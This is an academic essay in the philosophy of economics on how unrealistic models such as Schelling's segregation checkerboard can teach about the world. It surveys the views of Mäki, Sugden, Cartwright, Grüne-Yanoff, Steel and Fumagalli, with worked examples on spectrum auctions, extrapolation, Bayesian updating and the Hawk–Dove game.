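A model is a surrogate system when people examine it to learn about a target. They succeed if it resembles the target in the relevant ways, but it is still a surrogate system if it doesn't. A model becomes a substitute system when people study its properties without caring whether it resembles anything. Critics have long accused economists of doing this.

Mäki calls substitutes strong failures of representation, which seems harsh on work that never aimed to represent anything, such as Aumann's model of common knowledge of rationality. But he also calls the exploration of models an honourable scientific activity, and he lists several replies to the charge of studying a mere substitute. An economist can say that the model's connection with the world is very indirect, that the connection will become clear as the model develops, or that the work will produce tools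 for building surrogates later. These replies are hard to refute when they are made, because they are promises about future research.

Whether a model is a surrogate or a substitute depends on how people use it, not on what the model is like. If one group explores the model and another compares it with the world, the research community as a whole is using it as a surrogate. Schelling's checkerboard would be a substitute if nobody in the field ever compared it with real cities. Researchers who make that comparison are more likely to find out where the model goes wrong, but using it as a surrogate doesn't in itself make it more accurate.

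### Grades of credibility

Mäki thinks that "credible" has several senses, and that being able to imagine a model world is not enough for any of them. A mechanism is conceivable if we can think of it as possibly present in the target, given our general beliefs about society and the human mind. It is plausible if we believe it is likely to operate there, in a particular case or a class of cases. Plausibility requires specific evidence, which Schelling did not provide, though later researchers have looked for it.

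Persuasiveness and credit-worthiness are more social. Whether a model is persuasive depends partly on the audience's beliefs and the modeller's rhetorical skill. A model is credit-worthy if people see it as worth accepting and examining further. Schelling's model has been both for decades. But a substitute can also be both, so these qualities don't show that anyone has compared the model with the world.

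In Mäki's view, Sugden's worlds are credible because they satisfy the "www constraint", which Mäki names for "the way the world works". The constraint requires a model to cohere with our convictions about, for example, how people behave and how societies are structured. Mäki allows these convictions to come from scientific theory, observation, common sense and even political ideology, so a model can satisfy the constraint because it agrees with a prejudice. He also takes conceivability to be a fallible guide to possibility, and says that the way from conceivability to actuality is longer. Sjölin Wirling's examples from science fiction give us some reason to doubt that conceivability is a guide to possibility.

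### Where Mäki and Sugden still disagree

Mäki says he has never seen a stark contrast between Sugden's account and his own. He treats credible worlds as surrogates, and Hausman's conceptual exploration as the stage at which modellers work out what happens inside the model. On this reading, the three accounts describe different aspects of the same activity. This plausibly describes what modellers do, but Mäki and Sugden give different reasons for drawing a conclusion about a real city from a model.

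Sugden relies on similarity but declines to say which similarities count. Mäki specifies that the mechanism has to be the same in the model and the target, while nearly everything else can differ, in what he calls an "ocean of negative analogies". For example, it is hard to believe that a world in which prices adjust at infinite speed could be real, so on Sugden's account this assumption ought to count against a model. On Mäki's account, the assumption may just remove a delay, and we need only ask whether the remaining mechanism is credible.

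Mäki's answer is more informative than Sugden's but harder to use, because we usually don't know whether the model's mechanism is at work in the target, and that is often what we hoped to find out. His grades of credibility do not remove the difficulty. Conceivability is too weak to support a conclusion about what actually happens. Plausibility would be strong enough, but we can call a model plausible, in his sense, only if we already believe that its mechanism probably operates in the target, and that belief has to be supported by evidence about the target.

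Mäki also reinterprets Sugden's argument from Baltimore to Cleveland. He holds that real cities can serve as "natural models" of a mechanism when a description picks out the features related to it. This overstates the similarity between inferring from Baltimore and inferring from the checkerboard, because Baltimore also contains causes that nobody has described.

Mäki also draws a weaker conclusion than Sugden. Sugden wants some reason to believe that preferences contribute to actual segregation, while Mäki thinks that Schelling's model supports only a possible explanation of how segregation could have come about. In his 2020 paper, Mäki adds that a possible explanation can still matter for policy. If we assume that segregated neighbourhoods exist because people want to live with their own kind, we may decide to leave them alone. But if segregation may be an unintended result of mild preferences,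 there may be a case for intervening through housing or zoning policy. City officials would still want to know which explanation is true before spending much money.

### Grüne-Yanoff's objections

In *Isolation Is Not Characteristic of Models*, Grüne-Yanoff (2011) denies that isolation characterizes models in general. One of his reasons is that isolation is a step-by-step process that modellers rarely seem to follow. Neither Schelling nor the mathematician Vito Volterra started with a complicated representation and simplified it. Schelling recalled trying out neighbourhoods of different sizes and getting results that fascinated him, and Volterra proposed equations for predators and prey in the Mediterranean without having studied the fish.

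Mäki can reply, as he did to Sugden, that only the product matters. He can add that he claims isolation only for "an important class of models". Grüne-Yanoff finds it odd to speak of isolation where nobody has isolated anything, but he doesn't pursue the objection.

His comparison with experiments is harder to answer. An experimenter is limited by the materials. An animal survives only a limited dose of a poison, for example, and a researcher who tries to exceed it and fails learns something about the animal. Nothing about real cities limited the rules Schelling could give his coins. A chemist who removes impurities still has a real substance in the flask, whereas a theorist who assumes away disturbances has only what he or she wrote down, which may not exist anywhere. Mäki's distinction between process and product doesn't help with this, because the product may correspond to nothing real.

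Grüne-Yanoff also argues that an isolation needs a base to isolate from. In 1988 Vernon Smith and two colleagues published an experiment on trading in an artificial asset market. They noted that investors in earlier experiments, and in markets outside the laboratory, had different reasons to trade. They removed this feature by having all investors face the same uncertain dividends. Grüne-Yanoff finds nothing comparable in Schelling, who cites no data and mentions no properties of actual cities that his model leaves out. Mäki concedes that the mechanism on the checkerboard is only a possible one, so there was no real case from which Schelling could have extracted it.

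This seems to overstate how little Schelling said. His 1971 article sets aside discrimination and economic sorting to study individual choice, which is at least a rough description of what the model excludes. Mäki can add that a modeller may shield a merely possible mechanism from disturbances to see what it would do. But Schelling started with much less than Smith, whose laboratory traders were real people, so whatever causes their behaviour was present in the experiment.

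The most serious objection is about the isolated factor. In his 1992 account, Mäki allowed false assumptions about a factor's surroundings but not about the factor itself. Grüne-Yanoff argues that models usually break this rule. His main example is the assumption that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Real people often have no settled preference. Mäki could say that the assumption removes hesitation and the search for information, letting economists study how preferences affect choice.

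But an economist can't remove incompleteness the way a physicist removes air resistance. Physicists regard air resistance as a separate force and know roughly what the equation would look like with it put back. Without completeness, the standard utility function, which represents a person's preferences by numbers, is not defined, and most results in microeconomics depend on that function. Some theorists have since represented incomplete preferences by sets of utility functions, but Grüne-Yanoff says it is unclear what would become of the usual results. Completeness is part of how economists describe choice, so they can't check what choice would look like in the model without it.

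Mäki could reply, as he wrote in 2009, that isolation may involve whatever distortion is needed, including exaggeration of the features under study. But this gives up his 1992 rule, and with it the claim to tell nothing but the truth about the isolated factor. He could instead use the commentary to say that completeness is assumed for tractability and that only some other part of the mechanism should resemble the target. This is reasonable if the rest of the mechanism works the same way without completeness, but Grüne-Yanoff argues that nobody knows whether it does.

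Grüne-Yanoff would keep isolation as one way for a model to succeed, but he thinks we can also learn from models that don't isolate a real factor. He proposes checking whether any deliberately false assumption concerns the factor the model is meant to isolate. If one does, the model is unlikely to have isolated anything real. The check requires only what the modeller already knows about the target. Schelling's checkerboard fails a strict version of it, since the model assumes that people are content with three similar neighbours out of eight but ready to move when there are two, and presumably nobody has so exact a threshold. The false assumption may be harmless, but this is worth checking because, in the theorem about individuals in a ring, a slightly lower demand for similar neighbours leads to far larger blocks.

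## Showing that an isolated mechanism operates in reality

Mäki concedes that Schelling's model, even with Schelling's own remarks about it, establishes only a possible mechanism. Before we can say that the mechanism helps to segregate Detroit, we need to know two more things. First, the mechanism must be present there, which means that residents care about the mix of their neighbours and can move when they dislike it. Second, it must work the same way outside the model, so that the same preferences still push towards segregation when people also pay rent and choose schools. If we want to predict how segregated Detroit will be, we also need to know that other causes don't overwhelm the mechanism. But preferences can contribute to segregation even if discriminatory law contributes more.

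In the imagined city, the modeller can guarantee segregation by putting the mechanism in place and shielding it from disturbances. Mäki points out that the outcome is fragile in a real city, where nobody can block them all. He therefore wants us to infer the mechanism from the model rather than predict segregation. This is sensible, but it makes the conclusion harder to test, because the mechanism could be operating in a mixed city where something counteracts it, or be absent from a segregated one.

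### Capacities and Galileo's plane

Cartwright uses "capacity" to mean a cause's stable power to contribute to an effect. For example, a negatively charged body has the capacity to repel other negatively charged bodies, and it repels them even when something holds them in place. If a model reveals a capacity, we can expect the cause to make the same contribution outside the model, whatever other causes are acting there.

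Cartwright (2007), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, defends some unrealistic assumptions by comparing economic models with Galileo's experiments on rolling balls. Galileo made his plane as smooth as he could, and it would be silly to object that most slopes are rough. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a block that slides down a slope at an angle θ. Its acceleration is

g sin θ − μg cos θ

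where g is the acceleration of a body in free fall, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and μ measures the friction between the block and the slope. On a 30-degree slope, the block accelerates at 4.9 without friction and at about 3.2 if μ is 0.2. Gravity contributes 4.9 in both cases, so what we learn on the smooth slope remains true on the rough one.

Cartwright thinks many assumptions in economic models serve a different purpose. Economists have few general principles comparable to the laws of mechanics, and little follows from them alone. To get an interesting result, economists have to add a lot of structure, such as how many goods there are or who moves first. She calls the resulting problem "over constraint". The result depends on the added structure as well as on the factor under study, so we have no reason to expect it where the structure is different.

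Akerlof's market for used cars seems to have this problem, since all the trade came back once the worst car was worth $1,000 rather than nothing. We can't attribute a fixed effect on the volume of trade to asymmetric information, the way we attribute 4.9 to gravity. The worthless car helps produce the collapse in trade, whereas friction on Galileo's plane would only have obscured gravity's effect.

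Even in a good experiment, removing disturbances isn't enough to show that a factor has a stable capacity. Cartwright (2010), in *Models: Parables v Fables*, holds that we need "a great deal of highly varied independent evidence" before assuming that it has one. Physicists have such evidence for gravity, from falling bodies, tides and planets. She also compares models to parables, which need an interpretation from outside, whereas a fable usually comes with its moral attached. Schelling's model of coins on a board, for example, doesn't determine whether the lesson for Detroit is about race, about any two groups that can recognize each other, or about individual choices that add up to something nobody wanted.

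Cartwright also doubted that Schelling's result was robust even among models. She relied on work by the economists Pancs and Vriend, who considered people who always prefer more integration to less and don't mind whether they are in the majority or the minority. The patterns of segregation or integration depended on the kind of space these people lived in. Sugden replied in 2009 that this assumption is wholly different from Schelling's and leads to a very different process. If people merely want to avoid being heavily outnumbered, as Schelling assumed, segregation appears on different kinds of space.

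Sugden seems right about the models. But his reply makes it more important to find out which of the two preferences the residents of Detroit have, and we can't learn that from further work on checkerboards. His reply also doesn't answer Cartwright's more general complaint. He defends an induction from credible worlds to real ones, while she accepts such an inference only if we have independent reason to believe that the cause makes the same contribution in both.

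### The spectrum auctions

The philosophers Alexandrova and Northcott, in *Progress in Economics*, think that a model may supply the form of a causal hypothesis, which researchers then have to complete and test. This is a more modest role than revealing a capacity. Their main case is the US government's auctions of radio spectrum licences.

Auction theory includes many results like the following. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. Suppose there are two bidders, each of whom knows only her own valuation of the item, and valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the rival always bids half his valuation, a bid of b, up to one half, wins with probability 2b. A bidder with valuation v can then expect to gain

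2b(v − b)

which is largest when b = v/2. Each bidder does best to bid half her valuation if the other does the same. With n bidders, the corresponding share is (n − 1)/n, so ten bidders would each bid 90% of their valuations. The calculation assumes that the bidders are rational, are indifferent to risk and know how valuations are spread.

Alexandrova and Northcott read such a model as an "open formula", which says that first-price auctions cause bids below true valuations under conditions that someone still has to specify. The model's own assumptions are one set of such conditions, but a designer who can't make real bidders satisfy them may try others, including some that no theorist has mentioned. The original proof doesn't support the completed hypothesis, so researchers have to confirm it by finding an actual setting in which the cause produces the effect.

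In 1993, Congress allowed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to auction the licences it issues. Badly designed auctions had embarrassed other governments. In New Zealand, the winner owed only the second-highest bid, so a student who bid $5 for a small-town television station's licence paid nothing because nobody else had bid.

The FCC's seven auctions from 1994 to 1996 raised $20 billion and allocated several thousand licences. Similar licences sold for similar prices, and firms resold few of them in the following years. This suggests that the licences went to the firms that valued them most, though nobody could observe the valuations directly.

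Preston McAfee and John McMillan, two theorists who worked on the design, gave much of the credit to game theory. Theorists had argued for open bidding because of the "winner's curse", the tendency for the winner to be whoever most overestimates what the item is worth. Bidders who can see rival bids have less reason to fear this, so they should bid more. But theorists also knew that open bidding makes collusion easier, which reduces revenue, and they couldn't tell which effect would be larger. McMillan says that choosing an open auction required judgment, but gives little detail about what it was based on.

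The designers also couldn't start with a simple model and make its assumptions realistic one at a time. The models assumed perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets, and hardly any covered the sale of more than one item. No model covered the whole auction, in which the FCC was selling hundreds of licences to firms that wanted particular combinations. For example, a Minneapolis licence might be worth more to a company that already had the Chicago one.

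Charles Plott, an experimental economist at Caltech, tested auction designs in the laboratory. He found that when the price rose continuously, some bidders stayed in just to make a rival pay more, at the risk of winning something they didn't want. The resulting price bubbles were larger when bidders could tell that their rivals were still in. Even if the auction officially hid this information, bidders in the same room might hear the click of a key when someone dropped out.

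Plott's team also found that the effect of one rule often depended on the other rules and on details such as the software, so they tested whole packages. Caltech students took part in mock auctions on the FCC's own software, using valuations the experimenters had assigned them. The researchers then paid the same students to look for ways to derail the auction, and used a separate program to check the FCC's calculations. In the final design, which had more than 130 pages of rules, firms bid on all the licences at once, round after round, until nobody made a new bid.

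Alexandrova and Northcott argue that this history counts against capacities. If open bidding had a stable capacity to reduce the winner's curse, designers could have relied on it in a new auction. But Plott remained agnostic about what would happen when licences were worth more in combination, and the designers added other rules to deal with the curse. This shows that theorists didn't know enough about the supposed capacity to justify the design. Open bidding may still have the capacity, since a complicated setting can hide it.

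Because the tests covered whole packages, they gave the FCC good reason to use one set of rules with one piece of software, but much less reason to say what any single rule contributed. The designers could also make the real auction resemble the laboratory by using the same rules and software, an advantage that a student of segregation lacks because nobody can rebuild Detroit to match a checkerboard model.

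Even so, the bidders in the laboratory were Caltech students rather than telecommunications companies. The experimenters knew every student's valuation, so they could check that the right bidders won. For the real auction, researchers could only compare features such as price movements with those in the laboratory. The close match gave them reason to think the real prices were efficient too, but this inference relied on the two auctions being alike in ways they could not observe.

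### The extrapolator's circle

Extrapolation means applying a result from one population or system to another that may differ from it. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses the spectrum auctions as an example in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). *Comparative process tracing*, Russo's (2009) review of the book, identifies two problems that Steel wants an account of extrapolation to solve. The account must explain how we can extrapolate despite relevant differences, which nearly always exist. It must also avoid what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle, in which we need to know so much about the second system that we no longer need the first.

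Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a simple example of the circle. Suppose an experiment on population A shows that X causes Y through Z, and we want to know whether X also causes Y in population B. To justify the inference, we might check that the mechanism is the same in B. But once we know that X causes Z and Z causes Y in B, we know that X causes Y there without needing the experiment on A.

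Adjusting for known differences doesn't necessarily get us out of the circle. One of Khosrowi's examples concerns schooling, whose effect on test scores may depend on the amount of supplementary teaching, W. In a simple model, the effect of one more unit of schooling is

β + γW

where β is the effect without supplementary teaching and γ is how much each unit of W adds to it. Suppose that β = 1 and γ = 2 in the experimental population. If W averages 3 there, the effect is 7 points. If W averages only 1 in the target, we would expect 3 points. But perhaps students in the target stigmatize classmates who need extra teaching, so that it lowers their confidence and γ is −2. The effect is then −1, and the adjusted forecast has the wrong sign. An experiment on schooling in the target could reveal this, but it would also measure the very effect we were trying to extrapolate.

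Steel proposes comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the surrogate by looking for distinctive signs of each step. They then compare the surrogate with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. It helps if the mechanism has a bottleneck near the outcome, a stage through which every effect of the cause must pass. If the surrogate and target are alike there, researchers can leave many of the earlier stages unexamined.

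Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. Experiments had shown that it causes cancer in several animal species, to a degree that varies with how each species metabolizes it. People exposed to aflatoxin also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, another major cause of liver cancer, so the human data couldn't establish whether aflatoxin causes it in people. A comparison of metabolic mechanisms suggested that the rat was the best available model for humans, although significant differences remained.

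The comparison supports a fairly weak conclusion. Steel's theorem covers mechanisms in which no path from cause to effect counteracts another. If aflatoxin promotes cancer in rats through such a mechanism, it also promotes cancer in a human population exactly when some of its members have the mechanism intact. One person in a thousand would be enough, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how many cancers to expect. Russo adds that it doesn't identify the mechanism in the target, because different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities.

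Comparative process tracing avoids the circle only if we can tell where differences are likely without already knowing the target's mechanism. Biologists can often do this because they have compared many related species. This is harder when the target is the first of its kind, and an unexpected difference at a stage nobody examined could still invalidate the inference. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (Guala 2010) nevertheless calls Steel's method the best analysis of extrapolation then available, while allowing that some extrapolations may not need it.

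The method is also less useful for forecasting. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and some had cancer, so researchers were asking what had caused an observed effect. Khosrowi contrasts this with predicting what will happen when someone introduces a cause for the first time. The later stages of the mechanism have not yet responded to that cause, so the usual quantitative data can't show whether they will respond as they did in the surrogate. Khosrowi suggests that researchers may also need qualitative evidence. A new policy can change the mechanism too, because people may adopt different decision rules once they know about the policy.

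Early in a biomedical project, nobody knows the mechanism well enough to compare it across species, yet researchers still have to choose an animal to work with. Later, the textbook mechanism is often a composite of findings from many experimental set-ups, so comparing species with it relies on many earlier extrapolations. Researchers still count results from validated surrogates as evidence about the target, but they treat the conclusions as partly justified hypotheses and keep testing them.

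Evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular target can take several forms:

- Signs of the intermediate steps, preferably ones we wouldn't see if another mechanism were responsible. In Detroit, these might include households that move soon after the mix of their neighbours changes, although their rent, jobs and schools have stayed the same.
- A change in the outcome when someone changes the suspected cause, either in the target or in a close copy of it.
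- A similar contribution from the same cause in settings that differ widely from one another.
- A match between surrogate and target at the stages where we had most reason to expect a difference.
- Measurements of the other causes, and of how much the mechanism still contributes when they are present.

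## Minimal models and the refutation of impossibility claims: Grüne-Yanoff's account

All of this evidence comes from the target, or from something built to be like it. Grüne-Yanoff asks what we can learn from a model before anyone has such evidence or has shown that the model resembles a real system. He thinks the model can still give us a good reason to stop believing that something is impossible.

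### Minimal models and learning

In 2009 Grüne-Yanoff gave Schelling's checkerboard as an example of a minimal model, one that we assume does not resemble the world, follow laws of nature or isolate a real factor. *Not-so-minimal Models* (Casini 2014) quotes a passage in which he grants that real neighbourhoods, like the model's, are laid out in space and that real people can also tell one group from another. But Schelling doesn't use facts about real cities to justify the shape of the model's neighbourhoods or the way coins representing discontented people move.

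Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, holds that we learn from a model when it justifies a change in our confidence in some hypothesis about the world. Finding out how the coins behave doesn't count, because that is only knowledge of the model. It also isn't enough for the model to give someone the idea for a hypothesis. Philosophers often defend unrealistic models as a source of ideas, but Grüne-Yanoff points out that scientists also get ideas from taking a walk or reading the newspaper.

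He contrasts this with the usual way of learning from a model. Engineers put a scale model of an aeroplane in a wind tunnel and measure how it behaves. They draw a conclusion about the real aeroplane only after checking that its hull and wings have the same proportions as the model's. Grüne-Yanoff thinks we can sometimes learn from a model without that check, as long as the conclusion is about what is possible.

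### The argument

His argument needs an impossibility hypothesis that people actually believe. In Schelling's case we can set it out as follows:

1. Some people are confident that sharp segregation cannot arise without strong prejudice.
2. Schelling's model presents a relevant possibility in which sharp segregation arises without strong prejudice.
3. Anyone who learns of a relevant possibility that contradicts an impossibility hypothesis should become less confident in the hypothesis.
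4. So these people should become less confident that sharp segregation requires strong prejudice.

The first premise is Grüne-Yanoff's historical claim that people widely believed the hypothesis before Schelling, but he names nobody who did. Economic sorting can separate people by colour even if nobody minds the colour of their neighbours, so anyone who had thought about it would already have rejected the hypothesis as worded. The hypothesis should probably be that people's choices of neighbours cannot produce sharp segregation unless the people are strongly prejudiced. Similarly, we can learn from the theorems about optimal policies in this way only if they contradict a claim that somebody holds.

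The second premise depends on the word "relevant". If we dealt Schelling's coins onto the board at random, the pennies and dimes would very rarely land in two separate blocks. This would be segregation without prejudice, but it wouldn't change anyone's mind about cities. For Grüne-Yanoff, a possibility is relevant if the model is credible, and like Sugden, he explains credibility by comparing models with realistic novels. On Casini's reading, Grüne-Yanoff makes credibility depend entirely on the model's internal coherence and leaves out the fit with known causes that Sugden also wanted. Sjölin Wirling doubts that this kind of credibility is a guide to possibility.

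### How far confidence should fall

We can use Bayes's rule, which tells us how to revise a probability when new evidence comes in, to see how much this doubt matters. Let H be the impossibility hypothesis and E the discovery of a credible model that contradicts it. Suppose someone starts with a confidence of 0.9 in H. She thinks that theorists had a 0.2 chance of finding such a model if H is true and a 0.8 chance if H is false. These numbers are only for illustration. Her new confidence should be

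P(H | E) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

She has learned something in Grüne-Yanoff's sense, though she still thinks H is probably true. How much she learns depends mainly on the 0.2, the chance that theorists would find a credible model of something that can't really happen. The table shows her new confidence for other values of that chance, with the 0.9 and 0.8 unchanged.

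| Chance of finding a credible model if H is true | Confidence in H afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 |

If credibility were a perfect guide to possibility, the chance would be zero and a single credible model would refute H. If credible models of impossible things are as easy to find as credible models of possible ones, the chance is 0.8 and she should not change her mind. Novelists write convincingly about time travel and precognition, so a kind of credibility that models share with novels may put us near the top of the table.

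The number of people looking for a counterexample also matters. Suppose ten theorists try independently, each with the chances above, and we hear only that at least one succeeded. If H is true, the chance of this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. If H is false, it is almost 1. Her confidence then falls only from 0.90 to about 0.89. A counterexample is therefore weaker evidence when many people in the field are trying to produce one and nobody reports the failures.

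We could estimate the 0.2 from past cases by counting how often a credible model contradicted an impossibility claim that later turned out to be true, but only if researchers had settled those claims by some other means. It is hard to think of many such cases for claims like the one about segregation.

### What remains open

Even if her confidence in H fell to zero, she would know only that people's choices can produce sharp segregation without strong prejudice in some circumstances. She wouldn't know how often this happens, how large the effect is, or whether it happened in Detroit. Grüne-Yanoff accepts these limits and says he isn't claiming that such models justify beliefs about particular things in the actual world.

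Like Mäki, Grüne-Yanoff thinks a claim about possibility can matter for policy. In one of his examples, a policy maker learns that segregation can arise without racist preferences. She can no longer be sure that her city would become mixed if racism disappeared, but that uncertainty would be a poor reason to cut a programme against housing discrimination.

People who already thought the result was possible learn nothing from such a model, as Grüne-Yanoff himself says. With the same chances of 0.2 and 0.8, someone who starts with 0.1 confidence in H ends with about 0.03. He thinks part of a modeller's skill is sensing what other scientists wrongly believe to be impossible.

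### Other impossibility claims

The philosopher William Dray introduced the term "how-possibly explanation" in 1957 for an account of how something could have happened when people thought it couldn't. Grüne-Yanoff uses the later literature on such explanations to distinguish several ways of learning from models, and his examples show that some of these ways are more secure than others.

One example is a model of self-control by the psychiatrist George Ainslie. It assumes hyperbolic discounting, which means that the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. In a simple version, a reward of size A after a delay of D days is now worth

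A / (1 + D)

Suppose a person can have 10 today or 18 tomorrow. The 18 is worth only 9 to her now, so she takes the 10. Many researchers doubted that people discount in this way, because real people are not so impulsive and most addicts eventually recover. Ainslie answers that people treat their present choice as a prediction of their later ones. Suppose she will face the same choice again in two days and expects to choose the same way. Taking the smaller reward both times is worth 10 + 10/3, or about 13.3, to her now. Waiting both times is worth 9 + 18/4, or 13.5, so she waits.

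This refutes the claim that hyperbolic discounting is incompatible with moderate self-control, even if nobody shows that people really make such predictions. The arithmetic shows that the two are compatible if people do make them. Ainslie also takes the model to support the stronger conclusion that people do predict themselves, because he can think of few other processes that would moderate hyperbolic discounting. Grüne-Yanoff endorses this if alternatives really are hard to find. But they may be hard to find because nobody has thought of them yet, and the model can't help us rule this out.

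A model can also make us more confident that something is impossible. Axtell and colleagues (2002) simulated a Native American settlement in a valley in the southwestern United States, using data on soil and weather. Simulated households had children, split up or moved away depending on their harvests. They tried many versions of these rules and chose the one that best fitted the historical population, but even that version didn't reproduce the settlers' complete departure from the valley. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that we should be more confident that harvests alone could not have caused the departure, and that the model needs to include a cultural attraction from elsewhere.

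This inference is riskier than the one from the checkerboard. A single success can contradict a claim that something is impossible, but repeated failures don't prove such a claim, because the researchers may not have tried the right rule or the data on the soil may be wrong.

Another of his examples comes from Robert Trivers, who asked in 1971 how natural selection could favour the cooperation between cleaner fish and their hosts. The cleaner eats parasites off a larger fish, which could easily eat the cleaner but doesn't. Trivers listed conditions under which this restraint would benefit the host, including that new cleaners are difficult or dangerous to find and that the host can find the same cleaner again. Nobody had yet established that these conditions held, so this was only a possible explanation, but marine biologists could test it. That seems to make it the most useful of the examples.

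The settlement model uses real soil and weather data, and Trivers was writing about a real species, so by 2013 Grüne-Yanoff was also discussing models that have some similarity to the world. His examples are models that nobody has *established* as adequate representations of a real system. Many more models meet this condition than lack any similarity to the world.

### Fumagalli's objection

The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli argues in *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015) that we can't learn about real targets from minimal models unless we add information or presuppositions about those targets. In *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016), he objects that those who think we can learn from minimal models have never explained which features of the models are supposed to make this possible.

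This leaves Grüne-Yanoff with a dilemma over what makes the possibility a model describes relevant. If it is relevant because of something we know about the target, such as that people often dislike being heavily outnumbered, then we are relying on a link between the model and the world, and the model isn't minimal. If we have no such knowledge, the model may still change our minds, but it is hard to see what would justify the change.

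Besides the checkerboard, Fumagalli discusses the Hawk–Dove model of animal fights, which Maynard Smith developed with colleagues. Some biologists had thought that animals must hold back in fights for the good of the group. In the basic model, two animals contest a prize worth V. Hawks fight until one of them is injured, which costs the loser C, while doves only threaten and retreat if attacked. Two hawks get (V − C)/2 each on average, and two doves get V/2 each. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize. If a share p of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are

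hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
dove: (1 − p)V/2

These are equal when p = V/C. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 10, natural selection leads to a population with one hawk for every four doves. Both types then get an average payoff of 0.8. Most animals in this population hold back, even though each type spreads only by doing well for itself.

But if the harm from an injury (C) is smaller than the benefit of the prize (V), hawks always do better and the doves die out. The model therefore contradicts the old view only for animals that have more to lose from an injury than to gain from the prize. We believe such animals exist because of what we know about real animals. Without that knowledge, it would be unclear why the case with C above V is any more relevant to them than the case with C below V. Fumagalli seems right that the model alone doesn't justify changing anyone's beliefs about animals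 much.

Fumagalli also criticizes the definition of a minimal model. Almost any model resembles its target in some respect, so perhaps no model is minimal in the strict sense, in which case the claim that we can learn from minimal models is empty. Grüne-Yanoff sometimes suggests a broader definition that also covers models that nobody has established to resemble a specific target. Fumagalli thinks this makes the claim trivial, presumably because such a model may in fact resemble its target very well. But the claim doesn't seem trivial, because a resemblance that nobody knows about can't justify anyone in changing her mind, and we would still have to explain what does.

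Grüne-Yanoff sets aside some other defenders of minimal models because they mean something different by the term. Batterman and Rice, for example, allow a minimal model to have some relation to real systems and use it to explain why very different systems behave alike.

### Learning with background knowledge

Grüne-Yanoff had already conceded part of this in 2013, when he wrote that we learn from a model only in conjunction with what we already know and believe. The model presents those beliefs in a new way and helps us draw conclusions from them, and beings with unlimited reasoning ability would not need it. He added that the same is true of models that do represent their targets.

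This concession brings the two positions much closer than the titles of Fumagalli's papers suggest. Fumagalli allows that we can learn from a minimal model together with information about the target, and Grüne-Yanoff says that background knowledge is always involved. They still disagree about what kind of knowledge is needed. For Grüne-Yanoff, the model and the world need only fall under the same concept. A rule for moving coins and a family's decision to move house are both rules about when to migrate, even if they are otherwise nothing alike.

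Sharing a concept is not enough to make a possibility relevant. Dealing the coins at random is also a rule for where coins end up, and we dismissed the two blocks it occasionally produces. Schelling's rule is more interesting because it is somewhat like what people do. Grüne-Yanoff himself says that Schelling uses examples from restaurants, clubs and classrooms to connect one part of the model, the preference not to be in the minority, to the actual world. If this connection supports the argument, the checkerboard is a poor example of a model with no similarity to the world.

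### Casini's asset-pricing models

Casini agrees that very few economic models, if any, lack all similarity to the world, and he proposes to drop that condition from the definition of a minimal model. He also thinks we can learn much more from minimal models than Grüne-Yanoff allows. His evidence is two computer models of financial markets, in which prices result from the trades of many simulated individuals.

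On the standard theory, an asset's price reflects all available information, so a large price change requires important news from outside the market. Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi simulated a market with two main groups of traders. Fundamentalists buy when the price is below the asset's underlying value and sell when it is above. Chartists follow the price trend and the mood of other chartists. Traders can switch groups, depending partly on which has been more profitable. The underlying value changes at random, without unusually large jumps or turbulent periods. The simulated prices still have both, as real prices do, and the turbulence occurs when the share of chartists passes a critical level.

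In a model by Brian Arthur, Blake LeBaron and colleagues, each trader has 100 forecasting rules and regularly replaces the worst with new ones. When traders revise their rules slowly, they stop relying on past price movements, and prices behave as the standard theory predicts. When traders revise quickly, turbulent periods appear without any outside shock.

Both models count against the claim that large price swings require outside news, and Grüne-Yanoff accepts this kind of learning from models. Casini goes further and concludes that differences between traders explain the swings in real markets. He argues from robustness, since the swings appear in both models and over a wide range of settings. But he also relies on information about the world. He thinks it more psychologically plausible that traders differ than that they are all alike, and he notes that physicists and biologists find similar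 statistical patterns in systems whose parts differ from one another.

This makes his conclusion more credible, but it doesn't help Grüne-Yanoff against Fumagalli, who never denied that we can learn from a model together with information about its target. It also falls short of explaining real markets. Real traders differ, but real markets also have banks, regulators, borrowed money and constant news, and the two models don't show how much each contributes to the turbulence. Casini admits that they don't show which differences between traders are responsible.

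### Epistemic and objective possibility

The most recent replies to Fumagalli distinguish kinds of possibility. Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction. It is epistemically possible for a person if nothing she knows or believes rules it out, and objectively possible if it really could happen, whatever anyone knows. For someone who doesn't know silver's atomic number, it is epistemically possible that the number is 46, but this isn't objectively possible because the number is 47.

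Grüne-Yanoff said in 2013 that his argument is mostly about epistemic possibility. This is a more demanding standard than logical possibility, because a consistent story can still conflict with what we know, which is why a model that is merely consistent isn't enough to change our minds. But the standard may be too demanding for Schelling's model if we take the model literally. Grüne-Yanoff says that our knowledge doesn't rule out the model's environment and process, yet we know that no city is a square board whose residents move to the nearest suitable vacancy. We can't rule out a vaguer claim, for example that people leave when they are outnumbered and that this gradually separates the groups. To get from the model to this vaguer claim, we use our knowledge of real people to decide which of the model's features to keep.

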